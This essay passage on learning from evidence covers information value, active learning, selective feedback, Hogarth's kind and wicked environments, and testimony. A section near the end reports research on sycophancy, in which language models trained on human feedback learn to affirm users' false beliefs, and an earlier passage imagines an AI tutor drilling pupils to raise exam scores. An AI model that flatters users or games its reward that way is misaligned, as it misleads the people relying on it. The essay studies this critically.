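Suppose the newcomer's trip takes 15 minutes by the bridge and 25 by the ferry, or 35 if she walks to the bridge, finds it shut and goes back for the ferry. Her credence that the bridge is open is 0.2. Trying the bridge would take 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 35 = 31 minutes on average, so she should take the ferry. If she phoned the keeper first, she would use the bridge whenever it was open, and her trip would take 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 25 = 23 minutes on average. The call would save her an average of two minutes of travel, so she should make it if it takes less than that.

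Asking only the landlord, who is right 80% of the time, saves the newcomer no time. If he says "shut", she takes the ferry, as she would have anyway. If he says "open", her credence that the bridge is open rises to 0.5, and the bridge then takes 25 minutes on average, the same as the ferry. Asking only the woman at the bakery also saves no time if she is just as reliable. But if her answer is independent of his and both say "open", the newcomer's credence rises to 0.8 and the bridge takes 19 minutes on average, six fewer than the ferry. This happens on 16% of mornings, so asking both saves about one minute per morning on average. An agent that valued each question separately would ask neither person and miss this saving.

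Often an agent doesn't yet know what it will use an answer for. It can then choose tests by expected information gain, which is the average reduction in its uncertainty. For a credence p, the uncertainty is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

and the unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. The landlord's report reduces the newcomer's uncertainty about the bridge from 0.72 bits to 0.54 on average, so it is informative even though it isn't useful for this morning's decision.

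A test has a high expected gain when rival hypotheses make definite predictions that disagree. *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (Yuh, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drug that slows down an enzyme. The drug might compete with the molecule the enzyme acts on, or attach to another part of the enzyme. Both hypotheses may fit the first measurements, but they predict different reaction rates when the scientist adds a large amount of the molecule, so the scientist should run that experiment.

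People seem to follow this rule only roughly. Markant, Settles and Gureckis found in *Self-directed learning favors local, rather than global, uncertainty* that people prefer tests that decide between two possibilities at a time to tests whose results are uncertain across all the possibilities.

### Experiments on people and kittens

*Is it better to select or to receive?* (Markant and Gureckis, 2014) compared people who chose their own examples with people who received them. *When does passive learning improve the effectiveness of active learning?* (MacDonald and Frank, 2016) repeated the experiment online. Participants had to learn which of two television channels an antenna receives, which depended on either its size or its angle. Active learners set the size and angle themselves and then saw the channel. Passive learners saw antennas a computer had generated at random. In the repeat,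 which had 52 participants with 96 training examples each, active learners were more accurate on new antennas by 0.73 standard deviations, compared with 0.47 in the original. The 0.73 is a rough estimate because the sample was small.

Active learners might have done better just because they saw better examples. To check this, both pairs of researchers gave another group the same examples the active learners had chosen. In the replication, these "yoked" learners still did worse than the people who chose the examples. Markant and Gureckis suggest that people pick examples to test their own ideas, so those examples may not help someone who has a different idea in mind. Choosing might also keep people alert. The original study had some evidence against this, because active learners had no advantage when the channel depended on size and angle together, a rule that fewer people would think of testing.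 But MacDonald and Frank did find an advantage there, so alertness may be part of the explanation.

MacDonald and Frank also found that people who were given examples first and then chose their own improved more, and chose better examples, than people who did the reverse. A learner probably needs some idea of the problem before choosing her own examples helps much, and if that idea is wrong, she can choose examples that keep her from noticing the mistake.

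Richard Held and Alan Hein made a similar comparison in a 1963 experiment on kittens. They raised the kittens in the dark and put them in pairs in a lit carousel for three hours a day. One kitten in each pair walked and pulled the other along, so that both saw much the same things. Afterwards the kittens that had walked avoided the deep side of a visual cliff (an apparent drop under glass), while those that had ridden showed no sign of telling the deep side from the shallow one. In a later experiment the researchers covered each eye in turn, so that every kitten used one eye while walking and the other while riding. The kittens then passed the cliff test with the eye they had used while walking and failed it with the other.

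Other researchers had trouble replicating the carousel result, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that watching isn't enough. In 1988 Walk and colleagues showed toy cars racing on a track to kittens that couldn't walk around, to give them something interesting to watch, and these kittens did learn to tell the two sides apart. The riders in the carousel may have failed because they weren't paying attention. The carousel experiment also tested the use of sight to guide movement, which is quite different from learning whether a claim is true.

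Children can use play to investigate what watching left unclear. In 2007 Laura Schulz and Elizabeth Bonawitz showed preschoolers a box with two levers and two toys that popped up. Some children saw both levers pressed together, so they couldn't tell which lever worked which toy. When offered a new box as well, these children mostly kept playing with the old one, while children who had seen the levers work separately preferred the new one. Surprise has a similar effect on babies. In 2015 Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson reported that 11-month-olds who had seen a toy apparently pass through a wall tended to bang it, and those who had seen it apparently float tended to drop it.

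Children seem drawn to evidence that could resolve a puzzle, but this doesn't make them good at designing experiments. MacDonald and Frank cite work by Klahr and Nigam showing that schoolchildren are less effective at discovering the principles of a well-controlled experiment when left on their own.

### Must an AI learn from its own experience?

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that AI systems will have to learn mainly by acting. Their argument goes roughly like this:

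1. In fields such as mathematics, coding and science, AI systems have nearly used up what they can learn from human data.
2. New theorems and discoveries aren't in that data, because no human has made them yet.
3. If human experts reward a system according to how good its proposals look, it can't find strategies that the experts don't appreciate.
4. A system that copies human reasoning copies its mistakes too, and needs contact with the world to correct them.
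5. An agent that acts and observes the results gets data without these limits, and the data gets better as the agent does.
6. So agents have to learn mainly from their own experience if they are to go far beyond human knowledge.

Silver and Sutton's best example is AlphaProof, a program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs by humans and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. This supports premise 5, but in unusually good conditions, since the checker is fast and almost never wrong. A drug trial is slow and its results are noisy, and Silver and Sutton accept that physical experience takes time.

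For premise 4, they imagine systems trained on human thought from different periods. A system trained on thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem with spirits, and one from 300 years ago with Newtonian mechanics. The model that had learned to bake cakes at 450°F is a small example of the same dependence on training data.

The history doesn't quite support the conclusion, though. Somebody had to do the experiments that overturned Newton, but most physicists since then have only read about them. Premise 4 shows that a community of learners needs contact with the world, but not that each learner needs it first-hand.

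Premise 3 depends on the difference between a reward based on a judge's approval of a cake recipe and one based on the experience of a person who eats the cake. Silver and Sutton call the second kind "grounded" because it measures a consequence. But a grounded reward can still be a poor guide to truth. For example, they suggest rewarding an AI tutor for exam results, which it could raise by drilling pupils on likely questions. They propose using feedback from users to adjust the reward, which would help where users notice the problem.

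In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested how much a learner can get from experiments done by others. They built small artificial worlds with five variables, A to E, some of which affected others. An expert program intervened on each variable in turn, worked out the causes, and then took the action that would raise a chosen variable the most. The learner trained only by imitating records of the expert program. In the training worlds, D never affected E, even indirectly. In the test worlds, D was the strongest influence on E, and the learner had to discover this through its own interventions.

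The learner earned close to the highest possible reward, and its choices matched the expert's better than they matched simple rules of thumb or choices based on correlations. In worlds with ten variables, where a cue marked five as relevant, it learned to experiment on those five, even when it had never seen that combination before. Learners did much worse when Lampinen and colleagues let them only watch the new worlds, in both training and testing. Learners also generalised poorly when trained on only 195 causal structures instead of the original 1,277.

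Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text, did something similar. It had to find out by experiment whether a game rewarded unusual colours, shapes or textures. It first saw four worked examples in which one of these, such as texture, was never the answer. It could still discover that texture was the answer in a new game, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

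Pearl argued that a system which only fits data can't get beyond association, whatever it optimises. Lampinen and colleagues reply that the data a system passively learns from can include the results of interventions. A scientific paper reports what happened when the experimenters changed something, and a language model's training text contains many such reports. Their result is limited to tiny worlds with a few possible actions, and they acknowledge that learning by acting can be much more effective. Nor does it refute Silver and Sutton's main claim, because the learner never did better than the expert it imitated. But an agent can apparently learn how to experiment by reading, without experimenting itself, though it still needs new evidence to find out what is true in a new place.

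### Language models as experimenters

*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can do this in harder cases. It simulated 22 worlds with strange physics, such as forces that change over time or invisible particles. A model chooses where to place test particles, gets back slightly noisy measurements of how they moved, and repeats this for a fixed number of rounds. It then submits a written explanation and a program that predicts new movements. To pass, it needs a prediction error below 10% and an explanation score of at least 90%. Of the 11 models tested, the strongest passed about half the worlds, but consistently failed where they had to discover something hidden. Stronger models have come out since May 2026, so the best models may now pass more.

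The benchmark has an optional mode, a little like yoking, in which the particles start from random positions instead of ones the model chose. The difference in performance between the two modes shows how much the model gains from choosing. Open-source models did about equally well in both, so they gained little from choosing.

The model with the most accurate predictions also didn't have the best explanations. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports the same gap between good predictions and valid science on problems with fixed data, so bad experiments can't be the whole cause. Another cause may be that models make too little use of what they find. Wiemann and colleagues cite an analysis by Ríos-García and colleagues of models' reasoning in eight scientific fields. The models ignored evidence in 68% of cases and revised a belief in response to a refutation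 in only 26%.

*Model Discovery Agent* (2026) describes NewtonBench as an earlier set of 324 tasks in which a model chooses experiments to recover altered versions of known physical laws. Wiemann and colleagues report that leading models solved roughly 30% of its complex tasks, and that even a little noise halved their performance.

Yuh and colleagues divided the work between a language model, which proposes possible equations, and a separate program, which fits each one to the data, calculates how plausible it is, and picks the next experiment by expected information gain. The model then proposes new equations based on where the earlier ones went wrong. On four benchmarks, including NewtonBench, this system made more accurate predictions than other methods, though the comparison used only one language model, Claude Opus 5.5. Part of the improvement probably comes from better fitting rather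 than the choice of experiments. In a narrower comparison, choosing experiments to learn about both the form of the equation and the numbers in it worked better than choosing them to learn about either alone.

Their results suggest that even a very recent model is better at thinking of hypotheses than at weighing them and deciding what to test. But the formula can only choose between hypotheses already proposed. If the right equation isn't on the list, the most informative experiment may only help choose between two wrong ones. This is why the system keeps prompting the language model for more hypotheses.

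### Claims that nobody can test by acting

Suppose the landlord says that a flood destroyed the town's first bridge 300 years ago. The newcomer can't make the flood happen again, or stop it and see whether the bridge survives. An agent can't learn what caused a past event by intervening in it.

She can still choose where to look. If the bridge fell in a flood, there may be a layer of river mud over the broken piers, and if it burned, there may be charcoal. Digging there can help her tell which story is true. Asking the landlord to repeat himself would not help, because he would say the same thing either way. She can also run experiments now to test the general claims her reasoning depends on, for example by checking what sort of mud a flood leaves behind. Geologists and archaeologists work similarly. The case that an asteroid helped to kill off the dinosaurs began with a thin layer of clay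 that contained far more iridium than expected, a metal rare in the Earth's crust and more common in asteroids.

This depends on the event having left traces. Nobody can find out what the first bridge-keeper had for breakfast on the day the bridge opened unless someone wrote it down. A test may also be too dangerous or too expensive, or its answer may come too late to help. If the newcomer wonders whether she would have caught yesterday's ferry by leaving five minutes earlier, she can leave earlier tomorrow, but tomorrow's ferry may not run like yesterday's. On many such questions, her only evidence is what other people tell her, and she has to decide whether to believe them without being able to check.

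## How feedback from one's own choices can mislead

Even when the newcomer can check what people tell her, she mostly checks the claims of people she has decided to listen to. If she stops asking the landlord about the bridge, she also stops finding out whether he would have been right. This is selective feedback, which arrives only for the options the agent chose. It can leave a careful learner with a false opinion that nothing later corrects.

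### Dropping a good source

Suppose the newcomer starts with no idea how reliable the landlord is, and estimates his reliability the way she estimated the coin of unknown bias. After s correct reports and f wrong ones, her estimate is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). Every morning that the estimate is at least 0.5, she asks him and then walks to the bridge to see whether he was right. If the estimate falls below 0.5, which happens as soon as his wrong reports outnumber his correct ones, she never asks him again.

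In fact he is right 80% of the time. Let x be the chance that his errors ever outnumber his successes. His first report is wrong with probability 0.2, and then she drops him at once. If it is right, he is one ahead, and his errors have to gain on him twice before she drops him, once to draw level and once more to get in front. Each gain has the same chance x, so

x = 0.2 + 0.8x².

The solutions are 1 and 0.25. The right one is 0.25, because a source that is usually right tends to pull further ahead, and his errors may never catch up. In general, if a source is right with probability p, where p is more than a half, the chance is (1 − p)/p.

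A quarter of newcomers would therefore give up on a good source, and four out of five of those would do so after his first report, estimating his reliability at 1/3. They would keep that estimate because they would hear no more of his reports. A newcomer who overrates a bad source because his first reports happen to be right doesn't stay wrong for long, since she keeps asking him and sees his errors.

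| How often the source is right | Chance that she drops it | Average number of reports before she does |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11% | |
| 80% | 25% | |
| 60% | 67% | |
| 40% | 100% | 5 |
| 20% | 100% | 1.7 |

She conditionalised correctly, and 1/3 is the right estimate after one wrong report, given her prior. But conditionalisation is only a rule for responding to evidence, and she has stopped collecting any.

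### The hot stove effect

Mark Twain remarked that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a stove lid again, even a cold one. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call the general pattern the hot stove effect. They show that learners could become cautious simply by repeating what has worked, without the dislike of risk or change that people often use to explain caution in individuals and organisations.

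Suppose a ferry always takes 25 minutes, while a rowing boat is equally likely to take 15 or 35, so the two are equally fast on average. Suppose also that newcomers to the town try the boat and go back to the ferry for good as soon as their own boat trips average more than 25 minutes. Half of them will switch after a slow first trip, and the rest will switch sooner or later. A visitor who sees everybody taking the ferry might mistake this for timidity.

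New options are at a similar disadvantage. If someone tries a boat once and the crossing is slow, that crossing is her whole record of the boat, but one slow crossing hardly changes her average for a ferry she has taken a hundred times. People also tend to be bad at things they have just started doing.

Denrell proves in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the bias remains even if the learner chooses an option less often instead of dropping it completely. Say that newcomers who had a fast first crossing take the boat four more times that month, and those who had a slow one take it once more. The first group's average will be about (15 + 4 × 25)/5 = 23 minutes, and the second group's about (35 + 25)/2 = 30. Across both groups the boat seems to take 26.5 minutes instead of the true 25, because the first group's four later crossings dilute its good luck more than the second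 group's single later crossing dilutes its bad luck. Denrell also shows that most Bayesian learners will underestimate an option in this kind of situation.

Sharing results helps up to a point. *Misinformation and higher-order evidence* (Ball, Koliousis and colleagues, 2024) describes a town where half the dishes at the old restaurant are good and a new restaurant is slightly better. People eat at the new one only while they think it is probably better, and they tell each other about every dish, so someone who gives up on it still hears about it from the others. But in the paper's simulations of this pattern, everyone's credence that the new option was better could fall below 0.5, after which nobody tried it and no new evidence appeared.

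### Exploring, and what it costs

If the newcomer dropped the landlord only when his errors outnumbered his successes by three, the chance of losing him would fall from 25% to 0.25³, or about 1.6%. But with the same rule, she would keep a source that is right 40% of the time for an average of 15 reports instead of 5, and hear an average of nine falsehoods instead of three. Denrell and March describe this tradeoff in general terms. Slow learning, imprecise learning and bad memory all weaken the hot stove effect, since someone who forgets the landlord's errors will ask him again, but they also make people stay longer with options that really are poor.

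Or she could explore deliberately, by setting aside one morning in ten to ask a source she has dropped, whatever she thinks of him. If she dropped the landlord after a single error, his record would be level again after about 17 mornings on average, and she would ask him every day again. She might drop him again, but not permanently, and her estimate would settle at 80%. However, she would also keep going back to the bad sources. If she follows the 40% source every tenth morning, he will mislead her on 6% of mornings for as long as she lives there. She can reduce this by exploring less often as the records get longer.

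Exploring is much less risky when she can check an answer without acting on it. She passes the bridge anyway, so she could ask the landlord, ignore his answer and still see whether he was right.

How long she will be in town also matters, because if she is leaving on Friday, she has little use for a more accurate opinion of her landlord. The economist Michael Rothschild showed in 1974 that even a shopkeeper who experiments with two prices in the most profitable way possible may settle permanently on the worse one, because past a certain point further experiments cost more than they are likely to bring in. So a permanent mistake isn't always a sign that the agent explored badly, although an agent that mainly wants true beliefs should explore more than one that wants to make money.

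### Strangers in a trust game

Trusting strangers is a good test of whether feedback from people's own choices misleads them, because someone who refuses to trust a stranger usually never learns what the stranger would have done. In *Why So Cynical?*, Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2010) showed people short videos of strangers and had them decide whether to trust each stranger in a game with money. According to Jeremy Dean's summary, *The Trust Gap*, 120 people took part and watched 56 videos. Participants could keep €7.50 or give it to the stranger. If they gave it, the amount grew to €30, which the stranger could split evenly or keep.

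In an experiment on trust, participants decided whether to hand money to strangers, who could then share it or not. Participants initially estimated that 52% of the strangers would share, but 80% did. One group learned what the stranger had chosen after every decision, a second learned this only for strangers they had trusted, and a third received no feedback. The group with full feedback raised its estimate to 71% and handed over the money about 70% of the time. The other two groups stayed too cynical, according to *Trust as a personal resource* by Fetchenhauer, Dunning and colleagues. That later account says the bias disappeared with full feedback, but 71% is still below 80%, and the 2010 paper on the experiment claims only that cynicism was lower.

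Handing over the money pays better on average than keeping it if more than half of strangers share. Someone who believes that 52% share would expect to gain very little by handing it over, but at the true rate it returns an average of €12, compared with €7.50 for keeping the money.

The group with selective feedback is the puzzling one. Its members presumably trusted a fair number of strangers and saw most of them share, which should have raised their opinion of people in general. Perhaps they thought the people they had trusted were honest only because they had picked the honest ones. They never saw anything to contradict this, because they got no feedback on the strangers they had turned down.

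Psychologie Aktuell's *If only we knew how trustworthy we are* mentions another explanation for the cynicism, that people may underestimate others because it is better to be safe than sorry. In this game, though, misplaced trust and misplaced distrust both cost €7.50, so caution had no advantage. The participants could still have brought the habit from ordinary life, where a betrayal can do much more harm than a missed opportunity. The two explanations are compatible, since caution might be why people start at 52% and missing feedback why they stay there. The experiment is evidence mainly for the role of missing feedback, because the participants were already cynical when they arrived.

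Fetchenhauer and colleagues also report that senior managers at an international bank underestimated other people's trustworthiness in all 51 seminars where they played such a game. These games are anonymous and played for modest sums, so the newcomer shouldn't conclude that 80% of the town's used-car sellers are honest.

### Kind and wicked environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment "kind" if it gives accurate, plentiful feedback that connects outcomes to the judgements they bear on, and "wicked" if the feedback is poor, misleading or missing. His best-known example is a New York physician of the early twentieth century who had a reputation for spotting typhoid before anyone else could. The physician felt each patient's tongue, predicted typhoid, and was always right. His predictions came true because he didn't wash his hands between patients and was giving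 them the disease.

*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) makes the distinction more exact by comparing the cases a person learns from with the cases in which she uses what she learned. The environment is kind if the two match, apart from random error, and wicked if they differ systematically. Much of the noise in a kind environment averages out as cases accumulate, but a larger sample might not help in a wicked one.

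The main illustration is a manager who chooses staff by a test. Suppose she hires the 50 applicants out of 100 with the best scores, and 40 of them do well. She concludes that the test works. But if 40 of the 50 she turned away would also have done well, the test is worthless, and her records would look the same either way. The records can mislead her in other ways too. The people she hires may do well because she gives them excellent mentors. Or the local university may lower its standards without her noticing, so that this year's applicants aren't like the ones she learned from.

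Hogarth and colleagues count the hot stove effect among the wicked cases, and they advise making the environment kind where possible. In earlier work, Hogarth and Soyer asked people questions about probability that people typically get wrong. Participants answered quite accurately after watching the outcomes of a simulated random process one after another.

### When to trust an intuition

Much of what an experienced person learns from feedback takes the form of intuition, a judgement that comes to mind without visible reasoning. Daniel Kahneman, who spent much of his career showing how intuitions go wrong, and Gary Klein, who had long studied people with excellent intuitions, were surprised to agree on most things when they compared their views. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) sets two conditions for trusting an intuition. The environment must be regular enough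 to contain valid cues, and the person must have had enough opportunity to learn them, usually through long practice with prompt feedback.

Nurses in intensive care for newborns meet both conditions. Some of them could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests showed it, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and drew out a list of signs, a few of which were the opposite of the signs in adults. Other occupations fail for different reasons:

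| Judgement | Valid cues | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Fire commander: will this building collapse? | Yes | Prompt |
| Nurse: is this baby getting an infection? | Yes | Prompt |
| Trader: will this share go up? | Hardly any, since the price already reflects public information | Prompt |
| Political expert: what will happen here in ten years? | Few | Years late |
| Admissions officer: will this applicant do well? | Some | Late, and only for those admitted |

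The trader gets all the feedback anyone could want and still can't learn much from it, because there is so little to find.

Kahneman and Klein draw on a 1992 review in which James Shanteau sorted occupations by how well their experienced members performed. Livestock judges, test pilots, chess masters and grain inspectors did well. Stockbrokers, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges and personnel selectors did badly. Several in the second group see outcomes only for the people they accept or release. A judge who refuses bail never learns whether the defendant would have come back for trial. Shanteau's comparison doesn't show that this missing feedback caused the poor performance, since these jobs also involve predicting human behaviour, which is hard anyway.

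Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor may be an expert on unpaid bills and much weaker at spotting fraud, so intuition, like a source's reliability, has to be judged within a range of questions. People can't tell a skilled intuition from a wrong one by how it feels, because, as Kahneman and Klein stress, the wrong one can be just as compelling. A better guide is how regular the environment is and what chance the person has had to learn it.

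### When the reward is approval

Feedback on every choice can still mislead if it measures something other than the truth. Suppose the landlord wants his tenant to like him and notices that she smiles when he agrees with her. He could quickly learn to say the bridge is open whenever she hopes it is.

Language models can learn the same habit and affirm a user's belief even when it is false, which researchers call sycophancy. Developers often train models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found that human raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs.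 In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how a mild bias in the raters can become a strong one in the model. Suppose a user states a false belief, and raters choose the answer that agrees over the answer that corrects it 60% of the time. The usual method of turning such choices into rewards gives the agreeing answer a reward higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Idealized training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales, where r is the answer's reward and β measures how strongly training favors higher rewards. If all agreeing answers get one reward and all correcting answers another, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5^β.

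| Strength of training (β) | Model that agreed 30% of the time | Model that agreed 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 76% | 7% |
| 10 | 96% | 37% |

If raters had chosen the agreeing answer 40% of the time instead of 60%, training at strength 5 would have cut agreement from 30% to about 5%. The bias in the feedback determines whether the model learns to agree more or less often, and training amplifies that bias. A model that was already sure of the facts changes much less at first.

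Rewards vary from answer to answer. Answers that correct the user might earn more on average, while a few especially charming answers that agree with the user earn the most of all. Training gently on these rewards would then reduce agreement, but training hard on them could increase it. Shapira and colleagues found that such gaps in reward were common and shifted behaviour in every set-up they tried. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its level before training.

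A user's suggestion can also sway a reward model directly. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), reward models that had favoured the right answer switched to a wrong one 12% to 87% of the time after the user suggested it, depending on the model and the questions. On a set of school mathematics problems, a model with 0.6 billion parameters switched 60% of the time, and one from the same family with 8 billion switched 25% of the time. An attempt to remove the bias from the models' internal activity usually helped, but it raised one model's rate on those problems from 76% to 89%. These are small open models, and those in leading commercial systems may behave differently.

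Some deference to users is reasonable, because a user's opinion is often evidence. But a source that agrees with whatever the newcomer thinks gives her no new evidence, just as the woman at the bakery would give her none by repeating what the landlord said. On questions with known answers, developers can avoid this problem by rewarding correctness, and they can also use a scoring rule for confidence. But most questions people ask have no known answer to check against.

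### Is experience a poor teacher?

More experience does not always make a person's beliefs more accurate. The typhoid physician saw many patients, and each one made him more certain of something false. Forty years of turning strangers away could make a person more cynical than he was at twenty.

In the trust game, though, participants did learn from experience when it included the strangers they had turned down. All three groups watched strangers and made the same kind of decision, but they received different feedback, and the group that heard about everyone became much more accurate. The language models also learned, but they learned what the raters had rewarded. Together, these results suggest a different conclusion: a learner needs some feedback on options she would normally refuse, and the feedback has to depend on whether she was right.

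But good feedback isn't always enough. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were nearly worthless as predictions, yet he still felt strongly that he knew how each new candidate would turn out. Baseball scouts have had plenty of chances to learn which players succeed, yet they have often let a player's looks sway them. The participants in the trust game stopped at 71%.

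A learner may also be unable to tell from her record that the environment is wicked. The physician's record was perfect, and it would have looked the same if tongues had nothing to do with typhoid. He could have worked this out only by suspecting that his own hands were spreading the disease. Selective feedback is easier to notice, because an agent can usually remember what it turned down. The newcomer knows that she no longer asks the landlord. She could learn about him without following his advice by asking the woman at the bakery whether he has been right lately, provided that she has some reason to believe the woman.

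## Whether trust in what others say has to be earned

The newcomer can learn about the landlord's record from the woman at the bakery only if she has some reason to believe the woman. It isn't obvious where her first reason to believe anybody could come from, and philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about whether she needs such a reason.

Reductionists think trust in what others say has to be earned. In the chapter on miracles in his *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), David Hume called reasoning from testimony "more common, more useful, and even necessary to human life" (quoted in Gelfert's *Testimony*, 2018). But he thought its authority comes entirely from people's experience that reports usually match the facts. On his view, people should therefore believe a report less when witnesses disagree or when a witness has an interest in what he says. The view is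 called reductionism because it reduces the justification for believing testimony to perception, memory and inference.

Thomas Reid wrote in his *Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764) that nature gives people two matching dispositions, one to tell the truth and one to believe what they hear. He called the second the principle of credulity. He argued that trust does not come from experience, because it is strongest in small children and experience restrains it. If it came from experience, it would be weakest in small children and grow as they learned more. Tyler Burge reached a similar conclusion in 1993 without relying on psychology. He argued that an intelligible statement is a sign of a rational source, and a rational source is normally a source of truth, so a hearer may accept what she understands unless she has a stronger reason not to.

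According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reductionists hold that a hearer is justified in believing a speaker only if she has positive reasons, not themselves based on testimony, to think the testimony reliable. Anti-reductionists hold that it is enough for her to have no good reason for doubt. Both sides agree that she should stop believing a known liar, but they disagree about cases where she has no evidence either way. In Jennifer Lackey's example, aliens drop a notebook that seems to be in English and reports that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no particular reason to doubt this, but believing it seems foolish.

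### Coady's argument

C. A. J. Coady's *Testimony* (1992) contains the best-known attack on Hume's version, which tries to justify testimony as a whole. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. If reductionism is right, a person may believe testimony only because observation has shown that reports usually match the facts.
2. The observations are either her own or those of people in general.
3. If they are those of people in general, she knows about them mostly from testimony, so the argument is circular.
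4. If they are her own, she has far too few. Most people have never seen a baby born, traced the circulation of the blood or checked the map of the world.
5. Even her own observations often depend on language and facts she learned from others.
6. So if reductionism is right, hardly anyone is justified in believing much of what they hear.
7. But people often are justified in believing it, so reductionism is wrong.

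The main problem behind premise 4 is that the newcomer can't choose at random which reports to check, rather than how many she can check. If she checked 100 randomly chosen reports and found 90 of them true, she could be fairly sure that between 82% and 95% of all such reports are true, even if the town produced a million of them. But she can check reports about bridges and shop hours and not those about the circulation of the blood, and a good record on shop hours is little evidence of reliability on medicine. Elizabeth Fricker made a related point in 1994, that testimony is too mixed for its overall reliability to mean much. People are very reliable about what music they like and much less so about politics.

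Premise 5 treats two ways of depending on others as one. The newcomer's parents taught her the word "bridge", but her evidence that the bridge is open comes from seeing it, not from them. When she reads the gauge on the quay, though, she relies on someone's word that it measures the height of the river and that the scale is right. Many of her checks rely on testimony in this way. A reductionist could answer that what she hears and what she sees keep agreeing, which supports both, and that using some beliefs to check others is a difficulty for every source of knowledge, not only testimony.

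The argument reflects an underlying disagreement about whether people know things as individuals or as members of a community. According to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, anti-reductionists accuse reductionists of granting knowledge only to people who evaluate each claim for themselves, and hold that knowledge on this scale depends on belonging to a community.

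### Vetting one speaker at a time

Fricker is a reductionist too, but she gives up trying to justify testimony in general. On her view, the newcomer only needs grounds for thinking that this speaker is sincere and competent on this subject today. The landlord has caught the same ferry for years, he gains nothing by lying about it, and he was right last week when he said it left at eight. The newcomer can know all that without any opinion about how reliable people are in general, so premises 3 and 4 don't affect her.

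Trust in strangers is hard to explain on this local view. Like Morris in Chicago, a traveller who asks a passer-by the way to her hotel seems justified in believing the answer, though she knows nothing about the speaker. Tim Kenyon replied in 2013 that she knows a good deal about the situation, including that people rarely have a motive to lie about hotels. That seems right, but it is a belief about strangers in general, so the local view has to include a little of Hume's.

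A second objection is that people are bad at monitoring speakers. In 2006, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled the research on lie detection and found that people judged 61% of true statements and 53% of lies to be honest. In signal detection terms, that is a d′ of about 0.2, which is close to no discernment. But the people in these experiments mostly judged strangers by how they looked and sounded. Someone who knows the speaker's record, or the subject, has much more evidence to use. Many false reports are also honest mistakes, which watching the speaker would not reveal.

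Lackey takes a middle position. The hearer needs enough reason that relying on the speaker isn't irrational, which is much less than Fricker requires, and the speaker must actually be reliable. The traveller is justified in believing the man on the street if the man knows the area. The finder of the notebook isn't justified in believing it, because she has no idea whether aliens keep diaries, write novels or mean by "tiger" what we mean.

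On Lackey's view, two travellers could have the same reasons for believing what they are told, yet only one be justified, because the other happened to ask someone unreliable. Lackey can accept this because she is describing what it takes for testimony to go well. But a learner can act only on the part of the condition that concerns her own reasons, not on the speaker's reliability.

### The child who has to learn the language first

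Small children are a problem for any theory that requires reasons for trusting what others say. A two-year-old has confirmed very few of her parents' reports, and she is still learning the words she would need to understand the rest. If she had to vet speakers before believing them, it seems she could never begin to learn from them. Fricker (1995) exempts children in the developmental phase, letting them trust without reasons until they grow up. Children might meet Lackey's weaker requirement without an exemption. Reid needs no special rule for children because they are his best example of trust that doesn't depend on reasons.

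Reductionists may be able to say more than this. A child doesn't have to believe anyone to notice that people tend to make the sound "spoon" when there is a spoon around, just as she might notice that barking goes with dogs. By the time she has learned the word, she has also observed many occasions when what people said matched what was in front of them. Coady himself argued that if a tribe of Martians made reports that never matched the facts, a visitor could never work out what their words meant. He used this against Hume, to show that we could not have discovered the match between reports and facts to be missing. But his argument also implies that anyone who has learned a language has met a lot of true speech.

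That evidence covers only things like spoons and dogs, but a child also believes her parents about germs, the shape of the Earth and what happened before she was born. So some of her trust goes beyond her evidence, and the question is what she does when a speaker turns out to be wrong.

### Experiments on whom children trust

Koenig, Clément and Harris (2004), in *Trust in Testimony*, introduced three- and four-year-olds to two speakers, one who named familiar objects correctly and one who named them incorrectly. The speakers then gave different made-up names to objects the children had never seen. Children who could consistently say which speaker had been right or wrong preferred the accurate speaker's names for the new objects.

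Real speakers are seldom always right or always wrong. Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues (2007), in *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants*, therefore varied how often each speaker was right. In their first experiment, 41 children watched films in which two women named four familiar objects, and an inaccurate woman might call a brush a plate. The women then gave conflicting names, such as "toma" and "gobi", to each of four unfamiliar objects, one of which was a part from a toilet. The table shows the percentage of these objects for which children chose the name given by the woman who had been right more often. Guessing would give 50%.

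| Records of the two women | Three-year-olds | Four-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% right against 0% | 67% | 88% |
| 100% right against 25% | 68% | 80% |
| 75% right against 0% | 50% | 80% |

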